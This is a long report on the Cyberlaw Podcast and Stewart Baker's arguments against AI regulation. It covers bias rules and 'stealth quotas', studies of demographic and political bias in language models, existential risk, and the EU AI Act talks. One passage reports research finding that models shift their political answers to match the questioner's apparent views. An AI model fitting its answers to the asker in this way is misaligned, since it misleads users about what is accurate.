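# The Cyberlaw Podcast's critique of AI regulation: the EU AI Act, the Biden order and state rules

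## The podcast, its host and its panels

The Cyberlaw Podcast was a weekly American discussion programme about technology, security, privacy and government. Stewart Baker, a Washington lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, started it in 2013 and hosted its regular run until April 2024. In the last two years of that run, governments in Europe and the United States made their first large attempts to regulate artificial intelligence, and the panels argued about them most weeks. Baker thought most of the new rules went too far. He argued that they would hurt American companies, and that rules against biased AI would indirectly introduce racial and gender quotas. Several regular guests disagreed.

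Three measures are most important to this report. The EU AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, sets duties according to how risky an AI use or model is. The Biden order is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, in September 2024.

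### Stewart Baker

Baker came to AI from surveillance law. As Bracy recounts in *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies*, he was the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, when the agency was defending the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain for wiretaps. From 2005 to 2009 he was the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security. He created and staffed a directorate of 250 people there, according to *Stewart Baker*, a biography from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. He practised at the law firm Steptoe & Johnson before, between and after these posts, and remained a partner there until 2024. He also contributed to the intelligence sections of Project 2025, the policy programme that the conservative Heritage Foundation organised for the next Republican administration.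 He died while jogging on 30 April 2026, aged 78.

Baker's years at Homeland Security are the most useful background to his later arguments about AI. He led talks with European governments over airline passenger data, which Washington wanted for counterterrorism, and European data-protection authorities objected. By 2023 he had been arguing against European data law, on and off, for nearly two decades. That summer he released an hour-long debate with Max Schrems, the activist behind two legal challenges to the transfer of Europeans' personal data to the United States. So when the EU turned to regulating AI, Baker often drew comparisons with its privacy law.

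Baker's politics were conservative, though not consistently so. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Our Coblogger Stewart Baker Has Died* (2026), Eugene Volokh called his perspectives usually quite conservative, and at times more conservative than Volokh's own. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the online publication Lawfare, recalled his "exceedingly eccentric politics" in *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker*, a set of tributes by Antón, Chesney and colleagues (2026).

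He was not a libertarian, and he was comfortable with rules meant to improve security or transparency. In the 2023 show notes (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2023), he called new security requirements for medical devices overdue, approved of emergency cybersecurity orders for airports and aircraft operators, and predicted that water systems would not become more secure without new legislation. He also criticised Elon Musk for trying to overturn a California law that required social media companies to disclose how they moderate content. He objected to particular aims of AI regulation, above all addressing bias, and to regulators who acted before anyone knew what the technology would do.

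### The show and its run

In an ordinary episode, a few guests, many of them lawyers, each presented some of the week's news stories and Baker argued with them. The episode closed with a series of short items, and some weeks also included an interview with an author or an official. The podcast covered foreign-intelligence surveillance, TikTok, antitrust cases and ransomware as well as AI, but AI's share of the time grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. On 31 May 2023, Baker wrote that the episode began "the way many recent episodes have begun, with the latest AI news".

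Lawfare republished the podcast, and Lawfare's *Latest in Cyberlaw Podcast* lists 2023 episodes with titles such as "Debating AI Regulation" and "EUthanizing AI". Baker also posted episodes at The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog whose contributors are mostly law professors.

Episode 450 came out on 28 March 2023 and episode 500 on 11 April 2024, a pace of nearly one a week. In a note dated 2 April 2024, Baker announced that he would take a break after episode 500 and told listeners not to delete their subscriptions (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2024). He returned within a fortnight with episode 501, an interview with the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch about a book on US rivalry with China. Episode 502, The Cyberlaw Podcast's *The Digital Fourth Amendment with Orin Kerr* (2025), followed more than a year later and covered a law professor's theory of searches and seizures in a digital world.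 Neither interview was about AI regulation, and the episode directory lists no later episodes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the EU AI Act |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the Act |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the Biden order |
| 9 December 2023 | EU negotiators announce a political agreement on the Act |
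| 7 February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the Act |
| 11 April 2024 | Episode 500, the last weekly roundup |
| 22 April 2024 | Episode 501 |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden order |
| 30 May 2025 | Episode 502 |
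| 30 April 2026 | Baker dies |

The panels therefore ran during the long negotiation of the EU AI Act and the first five months of the Biden order, but stopped before the Act came into force or the order ended. Baker's comments on both were largely predictions, and events have since tested some of them. The weekly show overlapped with SB 1047 by about two months. Baker's notes from those months list a Utah AI bill among the short items for 2 April 2024 but do not mention SB 1047, so they give no basis for crediting the show with a position on it.

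### The regular voices on AI

Mark MacCarthy was the guest who argued most steadily for regulation. His book *Regulating Digital Industries* makes the case for public oversight of technology companies. Baker interviewed him about it in November 2023, offered a blurb calling it "egregiously wrong on almost every page", and recommended it to listeners anyway. MacCarthy wanted regulators to deal with copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. He regarded existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as a distraction from those problems. Baker took that risk more seriously, but doubted that the problems MacCarthy listed needed any new law specific to AI. The two were exceptions to the usual pattern, in which people who fear catastrophe want regulation and people who don't fear it oppose regulation.

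Jim Dempsey also leaned towards regulation, in a more procedural way. In November 2023, when the panel made fun of the White House budget office's detailed guidance on federal use of AI, he pushed back, saying the guidance would change what the government buys. Earlier that year he and MacCarthy had objected to Baker's quota argument. The background to that exchange is disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, if a strength test rejects many more women than men, the employer would have to show that the job requires the strength, even if it never meant to exclude women. But Dempsey did not automatically defend every AI law. Three weeks after the budget-office discussion, he and another guest, Michael Nelson, read a joint paper by Germany, France and Italy as a repudiation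 of the AI Act then under negotiation and a step towards lighter regulation.

Nick Weaver, whom Antón and colleagues list as a computer security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, gave the panels an engineering perspective. In February 2023 he and Chinny Sharma explained why chatbots were better at bluffing than at conveying facts, and that April he pointed out that ChatGPT's fabrications could damage people's reputations. He criticized what the systems did, and he was not hostile to regulators who acted on concrete problems. In October 2023 he cited California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise's permit after a serious accident as an example of AI regulation at work.

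Maury Shenk covered Europe. In January 2024 Baker recalled that the two had produced a proposal on liability for insecure software some twenty years earlier. Europe's privacy law is the familiar example of the Brussels Effect, the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in the EU. In May 2023 Shenk and Baker both doubted that the AI Act would spread as far, since companies could build products for the rest of the world and add European restrictions afterwards. Two months later, however, Shenk and MacCarthy defended the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when Baker asked what libel had to do with consumer protection. They argued that a chatbot's libels are a kind of deception, which the commission has authority to police, and Baker conceded in his notes that the answer was plausible.

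The other regulars usually agreed with Baker more. Jane Bambauer, a law professor, joined him in December 2023 in attacking draft California rules on automated decisions. The panels also described a "Sacramento effect", California's version of the Brussels Effect, in which companies that must obey the state's rules there often find it simplest to obey them across the country. Gus Hurwitz, whose name in The Cyberlaw Podcast's note of 16 February 2024 links to the University of Pennsylvania's law faculty, called the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Washington in July 2023 "a bag of promises". He and Baker judged some of them empty and others substantial.

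Michael Ellis, Baker's ally on and off the podcast, wrote articles with him on surveillance law. Baker (2026) was still citing them in Senate testimony three months before his death. Ellis presented the Biden order to listeners the day after Biden signed it. Sultan Meghji tended to play down announcements. In 2023 he did so with OpenAI's claim of a step towards preventing a dangerous superintelligence, and he doubted that the Senate's closed-door AI sessions would lead to legislation.

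Paul Rosenzweig, a homeland security consultant and former deputy assistant secretary for policy at Homeland Security, credited Baker with bringing him into the field, but he had some of the show's loudest arguments with Baker, mostly over whether officials had censored social media. He was quieter on AI. When MacCarthy and Baker argued about existential risk in June 2023, he remarked that people in the Biden administration were privately having the same argument.

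The panel changed every week, which affected how much opposition Baker met. A panel with MacCarthy or Dempsey on it could produce a real argument about regulation. In other weeks, a new AI rule might have no defender, but that was more a result of who was booked than of the rule's merits.

### The show notes as evidence

Baker usually wrote about a page of first-person notes for each episode, and these are the most convenient written record of the show. They are good evidence of when the panel discussed something, who was there and what Baker thought, but much weaker evidence of what anyone else thought. This is because they condense an hour of talk into about a page, and Baker chose what to include while being part of the argument himself.

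In his note of 9 May 2023, for example, Baker states his view that efforts to remove bias from AI are a disguised way of spreading quotas, then adds that this "provokes lively pushback from Jim Dempsey and Mark", but he doesn't record what the two men said. In December of that year he gave his reason for thinking that AI users need no special security rules, and recorded only that Shenk pushed back. A guest's silence in the notes is therefore poor evidence of agreement. The description of existential risk as a "sci-fi distraction" is Baker's summary of MacCarthy, who may have put it more carefully. Only the recording can confirm a guest's exact words.

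Some notes are not in Baker's voice. Brian Fleming hosted several episodes in his absence, including those of 18 January, 14 February and 25 April 2023, and their notes refer to the panel in the third person. The note of 13 March 2024 does too, although Baker took part in that episode.

Baker also sounds as if he is enjoying himself. In the tributes that Antón and colleagues published, Rosenzweig admitted that Baker would occasionally say something outrageous just to see the reaction, but thought that nearly all of his provocation was meant to expose hidden assumptions and weak foundations. It therefore seems fair to discount the insults in the notes and focus on the argument.

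Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar who opposed Baker on most policy questions for decades, wrote that Baker reasoned so carefully that looking for a flaw in his logic seldom worked. The trouble was in how Baker framed the question, so anyone who disagreed had to reject the framing. Baker's quota argument is an example. If the only way to prove that an AI system is biased is to show that its results depart from proportional representation, then a rule against bias does push companies towards quotas. His opponents had to contest the premise that bias can't be proved any other way.

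## 2022 to 2024: bias rules, quotas and existential risk

Baker worked out the quota argument shortly before ChatGPT came out. In the summer of 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a privacy bill with a section on algorithms. In October the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about people. The bill never passed, and the Blueprint was nonbinding, as JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* points out, but Baker thought both would help to spread quotas. He explained why in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas*, a long post published just before the podcast discussed the Blueprint on 12 October.

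### How a bias rule could become a quota

The bill would have required companies to mitigate any "disparate impact" of their algorithms on protected groups, and the Blueprint counted "unjustified different treatment or impacts" as discrimination. Baker took both to mean that a gap between groups is itself the harm. But groups differ, for reasons that include discrimination, history and individual choices, so an algorithm that predicts accurately will usually reproduce some gap. A court can ask a manager to explain such a gap, but Baker thought nobody could get an explanation out of a neural network. In his view, a company therefore could not separate the legitimate causes of the gap from the illegitimate ones, and could only change the results.

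Developers can do that by training the model on invented data in which, for example, men and women earn the same, or by penalising it during training whenever its results have the wrong demographics. Baker imagined an Ivy League college that trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades students later earned. He expected the model to pick many Asian students and few from other minorities, and regulators to demand retraining until the balance changed. The retrained model would still find the strongest applicants within each group, but some people would lose a place because of their race.

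He called these quotas stealthy because the vendor would build them into the software before selling it. The buyer would see a product advertised as free of bias, and the rejected applicant would learn only that the computer had ranked someone else higher.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's hiring tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. Group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's. Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, officials generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The company has 80 places to fill and wants to avoid a lawsuit.

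| Outcome | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as it stands | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Smallest change that meets the guideline | 44 | 36 | 0.82 |
| Equal results | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

One way to reach 44 and 36 is to set a lower passing score for group B. Six applicants from A then lose their places to six from B who scored worse, which is the quota Baker had in mind. But the company might discover that the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment history, and that these gaps are more common in group B but don't predict job performance. If it removes that factor, it could reach the same 44 and 36 while judging everyone by the same rule, and the tool might well predict better. Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, argues that whoever develops or deploys a predictive model should have a duty to search for less discriminatory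 versions like this one. The search can fail, because sometimes the most accurate tool has the largest gap between groups.

The company could also keep its 50 and 30 and defend them. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer can justify a practice with a disparate impact by showing it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but it can still lose if it refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller impact. The same act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs because of race or sex. So the first option in the example, the lower passing score for group B, is illegal in hiring.

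Baker's posts do not discuss that ban. On the job-relatedness defence, he wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions* (2024) that few if any hiring qualifications clearly survive it in practice. That is too strong. In 2002, for instance, a federal appeals court upheld a running test for Philadelphia's transit police that far fewer women than men could pass. However, the Supreme Court has shared Baker's concern about the incentive to use quotas. He quoted its 1989 warning that disparate-impact liability can leave an employer "little choice" but to use them, and a defence that takes years of litigation may not reassure a cautious company.

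The law is also weakest in the cases that most worried Baker. The 1991 ban covers employment tests but not loans or college admissions. Even in hiring, it is unclear whether the ban applies to a vendor that penalises a model for unequal results during training, since nobody alters an applicant's score afterwards.

### Weaver's reply

Nick Weaver argued on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* that the bias was real. Baker (2022) summarised him as calling AI a source of "secondhand racism and sexism" that would last until people forced algorithms to explain their results. On this view, a model that learns from biased decisions will repeat them, so leaving it alone is not neutral.

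Two cases in the White House Blueprint's chapter *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* support him. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from the company's mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A widely used health-care algorithm predicted patients' needs from their past costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm rated them as less needy. Researchers showed that predicting active chronic conditions instead would reduce the bias. Neither tool needs a quota to fix it, and the health-care fix also makes the algorithm better at identifying patients' needs.

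The chapter also contradicts Baker's claim that the Blueprint allowed no justification for a disparity. It asks organisations to document each disparity along with "a justification for any continued use of the system". Baker's account of its ambitions was more accurate. The chapter says that disparities which cause meaningful harm or violate "equity goals" should be mitigated, and it openly aims to go beyond existing law.

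Baker and Weaver did agree that the lack of explanations for models' decisions was a serious problem. The quota argument depends on nobody being able to see why a model treats groups differently, but by 31 May 2023 Baker was noting research suggesting that explainability "might not be quite as impossible as researchers once thought", according to The Cyberlaw Podcast.

### Four agencies and a privacy bill

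On 25 April 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023) quotes their main legal point, that "existing legal authorities" already apply to such systems. In the CFPB's press release (2023), the employment commission's chair promised to stop AI from becoming "a high-tech pathway to discrimination".

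Baker conceded on 2 May that the agencies' claim of authority was plausible. But he saw no way to bring such cases without treating "any deviation from proportional representation" as discrimination, so he called the statement a surreptitious way to introduce quotas. He repeated the argument a week later in his exchange with Jim Dempsey and Mark MacCarthy. The Amazon tool is a counterexample, because a regulator could show, without counting how many women the company hired, that the word "women's" lowered a score. The agencies were also relying on existing law, so employers kept their existing defences.

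The podcast's criticism applied better to the next federal privacy bill. The April 2024 draft would have made large data holders assess algorithms that posed a "consequential risk of harm", according to Inside Privacy's *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024). Baker and Adam Hickey debated the wording on 11 April. Baker, in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, charged that the bill would effectively overturn the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. He thought business lobbyists would accept this because they wanted protection from accusations of discrimination and a single federal privacy law instead of many state ones.

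In his May post on college admissions, Baker examined the draft in detail. It required companies to reduce the risk that their algorithms would cause a disparate impact, and he found no business-necessity defence in it. It defined algorithms so broadly that a spreadsheet would count. It also exempted discrimination meant to diversify "an applicant, participant, or customer pool", which could have protected a company that chose the lower passing score in the example above.

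Baker overstated some of this. He wrote that if minority applicants did poorly on a lifeguard's swimming test, the employer would have to adjust its spreadsheet until the groups' scores matched, but the draft referred to reducing a risk. A court might also have interpreted "disparate impact" to include the usual defence. Still, this draft fits his argument better than the other measures he attacked on these grounds, because it combined pressure to close gaps with legal protection for using race to close them.

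A new draft in May dropped most of the language. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, Baker objected that companies would still have to mitigate harm to groups. He proposed banning the use of race, sex and similar traits to change an algorithm's outcomes, except to remedy proven discrimination, and requiring notice to anyone who lost out under the exception. He added that nobody should make such adjustments where better accuracy would solve the problem, as better cameras, lighting and training data largely had in face recognition. This is close to Weaver's position, since it accepts that some apparent bias is a technical fault that engineers can fix.

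The following draft contained no algorithmic discrimination provisions, and Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (2024) confirms that the bill introduced on 25 June no longer had its "Civil Rights and Algorithms" section. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, Baker wrote that committee members and staff had clearly been responding to his posts, though he never learned which ones. The timing fits, but the claim that his posts had influence is his own. The bill then died without a floor vote.

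### Which way the models lean

Baker also believed that developers were already overcorrecting. In November 2023 he complained that image generators kept inventing Black and female judges for the European Court of Justice. In 2024 he cited Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis when asked for German soldiers of the 1940s.

His best quantitative evidence came from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, in which yes was always the good outcome for the person. They varied only the person's age, race and gender, which gave 9,450 questions. Compared with the baseline, a 60-year-old white man, the model was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary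 people and people who were not white, and less likely for people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when the researchers suggested race through names instead of stating it.

In December 2023 Baker told listeners that the paper had "buried" a severe bias against older white men. He was right about the direction of the bias, but Tamkin and colleagues reported the pattern in their introduction. They also measured age, race and gender separately and did not test whether the combination had an effect of its own. The bias was easy to reduce. Adding a statement to the prompt that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographics, lowered the average score to about 0.15 on the paper's scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of a yes into about 54%.

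The paper partly supports the quota argument and partly weakens it. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that training meant to counter racism and sexism had overgeneralised, which is close to what Baker feared. However, they found the bias by changing one trait at a time and comparing the answers, which did not require assuming that fair results are proportional.

Later studies using similar methods confirm that the direction of bias can change. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3 points and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

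Other tests give more mixed results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit with over 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. It also cites a study in which résumé-search software favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés but recommended lower pay for the women. Baker was right that newer chatbots often favour the groups that bias rules are meant to protect, but wrong if he thought complaints of bias against those groups were therefore outdated.

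While arguing with Dempsey on 28 March 2023, he also said that AI output scored "left/libertarian on 14 of 15 standard tests", and that press stories about AI "wrong think" served to justify imposing left-wing values on it. The figure matches Rozado (2023), who gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, 14 of which classed its answers as left-leaning. According to the Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*, Rozado typed every question into ChatGPT and entered its replies in the online versions of the tests. Some of the tests were serious instruments and others were web quizzes, so "standard" was an overstatement.

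Later testing supports the finding that models lean left. *POW* (2025) reports that Rozado found 23 of 24 models left of centre in a 2024 follow-up. The cause is less clear. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes the lean mainly to training text, in which case it could have arisen without anyone imposing it.

For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers from six leading models. On the most partisan survey questions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70 to 77% of the time. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, that fell to between 14 and 43%. The models that had leaned furthest left moved the most, which suggests that they were partly fitting their answers to the questioner's apparent views.

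### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump's second administration acted on both of Baker's complaints. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations for recipients of federal money. A July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Its examples of bias include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Officials will have trouble testing for neutrality if the political views a model expresses depend on who is asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found.

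The orders did not repeal the 1991 act, so applicants can still sue. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Companies therefore still have a reason to watch the gap between groups, even though federal agencies no longer press them to.

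### Existential risk

Baker sounds less like a familiar opponent of regulation when he discusses existential risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 4 April Baker allowed that there might be a safety reason to worry about the speed of progress, but he found the letter "hardly persuasive", especially when "safety" seemed to be mostly about "stamping out bad pronouns". A week later he wrote that the most ambitious AI projects did raise a potential existential issue. His quarrel over bias had made him distrust AI safety advocates and their vocabulary, but he did not dismiss the danger.

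He defended that position against MacCarthy twice. On 9 May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned of existential risks, MacCarthy called those risks a fantasy, and Baker and another guest, Nate Jones, debated the point with him. On 6 June they discussed a new appeal from AI researchers. Baker wrote in his notes, which appear in Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, that he was "utterly flummoxed" by the refusal of people on the left even to discuss existential threats until they had dealt with more immediate proposals. He responded to MacCarthy's own list of problems by saying that copyright owners were already suing, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue fraud and monopoly, and harms to privacy were still speculative.

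MacCarthy had a fair case for dealing with fraud first, since legislators have limited time and fraud was already happening, but this doesn't affect whether the larger danger is real. Baker's own concern also fluctuated. On 31 October 2023 he and the author Scott Shapiro wondered how dangerous AI could be when the most advanced models got multiplication right only 85% of the time. This was a weak argument, because they were judging a future risk by the mistakes of 2023's models.

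By 2 April 2024, Baker was recommending a report that Gladstone AI, a small American company, had written for the State Department's export control agency. David Kris summarised it on the show. Baker called it a "useful antidote" to the many people who saw no reason to worry. He thought some of them feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from issues such as face recognition. According to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he found the report's account of the danger more persuasive than its "prescriptions for regulation", which included a new federal agency and a legal limit on the computing power that developers could use to train a model without permission. Baker did not explain in his notes why he found these less persuasive, or what he would have done instead.

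## 2023 to 2026: the EU AI Act

Baker was not persuaded by the Gladstone report's remedies, and he liked the European Union's even less. Between May 2023 and February 2024 he argued that the AI Act was premature, was protectionism aimed at American companies, and would have little influence outside Europe.

### How the Act works

*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) traces the law to a European Commission white paper of February 2020, which led to a first draft in April 2021. That draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and listed others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Companies selling high-risk software would have to control its risks, document how it works and make sure a person could oversee it. Companies providing chatbots would only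 have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, and most other AI, such as spam filters, would be subject to no new duties.

The model behind ChatGPT can write a poem or rank job applicants, so it doesn't fit neatly into a list of uses. The member governments had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament added its own in 2023. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note, explains that the governments wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while the Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying "foundation models" before anyone built a product on them.

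The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Free and open-source models are mostly exempt. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or security, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The draft of 28 November 2023 set the threshold ten times higher.

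### The show's running commentary

In his notes of 16 May 2023 for The Cyberlaw Podcast, Baker wrote that the Act had started as a coherent, if aggressive, policy on high-risk AI and had collapsed into "a welter of half-thought-out improvisations" after ChatGPT's success. He and Maury Shenk expected companies to add European restrictions as an afterthought, partly because Europe had less legal power over AI than over personal data. European privacy law can apply to Europeans' data on a server in California, but they saw the AI Act as essentially a rule about what companies could sell in the EU.

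On 21 June the panel debated whether Europe could lead the world in AI regulation without an AI industry. Baker thought that having no industry made this easier, and cited a Stanford study suggesting that every model so far violated the Act. The study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), identified 22 requirements for foundation models in the Parliament's draft. The researchers scored ten providers on the 12 they could judge from public information, giving up to 4 points for each, for a maximum of 48.

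Tech Brew (2023) reported that the open model BLOOM came first with 36 points, followed by Google's PaLM 2 with 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 with 25 and Meta's LLaMA with 21. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and the German company Aleph Alpha's Luminous scored less than 10, according to Techzine's *Foundation models largely non-compliant with AI Act*.

Baker was right that no model in the study fully met the draft, at least as the researchers interpreted it. He could have made a stronger case, because the researchers left out some of the most demanding requirements because they had no way to assess them. But the draft wasn't yet law, so nobody was violating it. A low score also often meant only that a company hadn't published something, such as how much energy it used in training.

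The researchers also drew a very different conclusion from Baker's. The better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement added up to 42 out of 48 points, so they judged compliance feasible and wanted the EU to enact the law. One of them, Kevin Klyman, said in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) that companies disclosed so little about their safeguards that "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

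On 5 July, Baker discussed an open letter from European business leaders who were also critical of the EU's approach. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, reported that the signers included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist. Baker remarked "And you thought I was the EU-basher" after quoting their complaint that the Parliament's approach was bureaucratic and ineffective.

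The full *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* is friendlier to regulation than his excerpt. It accepts an "undeniable need for proper regulation" and supports mandatory safety testing before release and standard labels on AI-generated content. The signers objected to putting detailed rules for generative AI in the statute. They wanted the law to state broad principles, which an expert EU body would apply and keep up to date. The final Act partly takes this approach by leaving much of the detail to a code of practice and a new AI Office within the Commission.

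On 26 July, Baker criticized the EU's diplomacy. Reuters' *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark* reported that the EU had sent officials to at least ten Asian countries to promote its approach and had met a lukewarm response. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Leaders Bring Washington a Bag of Promises*, Baker advised Europeans who disliked being called "regulatory neocolonialists" to stop telling former colonies to change their laws. It was a good joke, but it described the campaign poorly, because the countries included Japan, which was never a European colony, as well as India and Singapore, and all of them were free to refuse.

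In October, Spain, which then chaired the governments' side of the talks, proposed three tiers of rules. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the first two tiers as transparency duties for all foundation models and extra requirements for "very capable" ones. The third tier was for the most widely used systems, determined by their total number of users, according to Benzinga.

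Nate Jones described this plan to listeners on 24 October as version 3.0 of the Act. Baker pointed out that it included fees to fund enforcement, and suggested that officials were already tailoring the rules to collect money from popular models that weren't especially risky. But popularity matters to risk, because a fault in a widely used model can affect more people. The final Act has no such fee for model providers and no tier for widely used systems, although the Commission can still consider a model's reach when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

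Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that France and Germany opposed the tiers. On 14 November Mark MacCarthy explained that their demand for an overhaul had led the Parliament's negotiators to walk out. Baker blamed the drafters, who he said had been so eager to hurt American companies that they accidentally hurt a French and a German one too, presumably Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Brussels Defect*, he wrote that the EU had released the Act "much too early" in pursuit of the Brussels Effect.

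Italy then joined the two objecting governments, and all three agreed on what Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’* calls "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. On 28 November, Jim Dempsey and Michael Nelson interpreted the joint paper as a repudiation of the Act, and Baker suggested renaming the law the OBE Act, for "overtaken by events". Eleven days later, the negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties for these models. Dempsey and Nelson seem to have mistaken the three governments' bargaining position for their final one.

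Baker made his clearest prediction on 6 February 2024, when, according to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he expected no "GDPR-style triumph for Europe". The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. He thought the European market was now small enough for AI companies to ignore if regulators became too arbitrary. His notes don't record any guest defending the Act at length, so the best arguments for it come from outside the show.

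### Competitiveness

Baker also thought American politicians were wrong to treat regulation as a race. In May 2023 he mocked Senator Richard Blumenthal for "panicking" that "Europe is ahead of us". In Baker's view, Europe was ahead only in regulation that would kill its industry. A month later he criticised Senator Mark Warner for a similar worry. In Lawfare's *Sen. Schumer Tackles AI Regulation*, he wrote that anyone with this complaint "doesn't quite understand the race we're running".

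There is a reasonable case for Blumenthal's worry. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues argued that governments had failed to make social media platforms transparent enough, that this had led to many of the platforms' harms, and that governments shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. AI companies were also becoming more secretive. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety.

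Baker gave his economic evidence on 18 July 2023, after Shenk explained why Meta's new social network, Threads, wouldn't be available in Europe soon. Baker said that fifteen years earlier the American and EU economies had each produced about $15 trillion a year, and that American output had since grown to nearly $25 trillion while Europe's had "scarcely grown". He found it hard to believe that EU technology policy hadn't contributed to the gap.

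World Bank figures in current dollars support the comparison, and are slightly worse for Europe than Baker's. The 27 current EU members produced about $16.3 trillion in 2008 and $16.8 trillion in 2022, while American output rose from about $14.8 trillion to $26 trillion. But much of this gap comes from the exchange rate. The euro averaged about $1.47 in 2008 and $1.05 in 2022. At the 2008 rate, Europe's 2022 output would have been worth more than $23 trillion.

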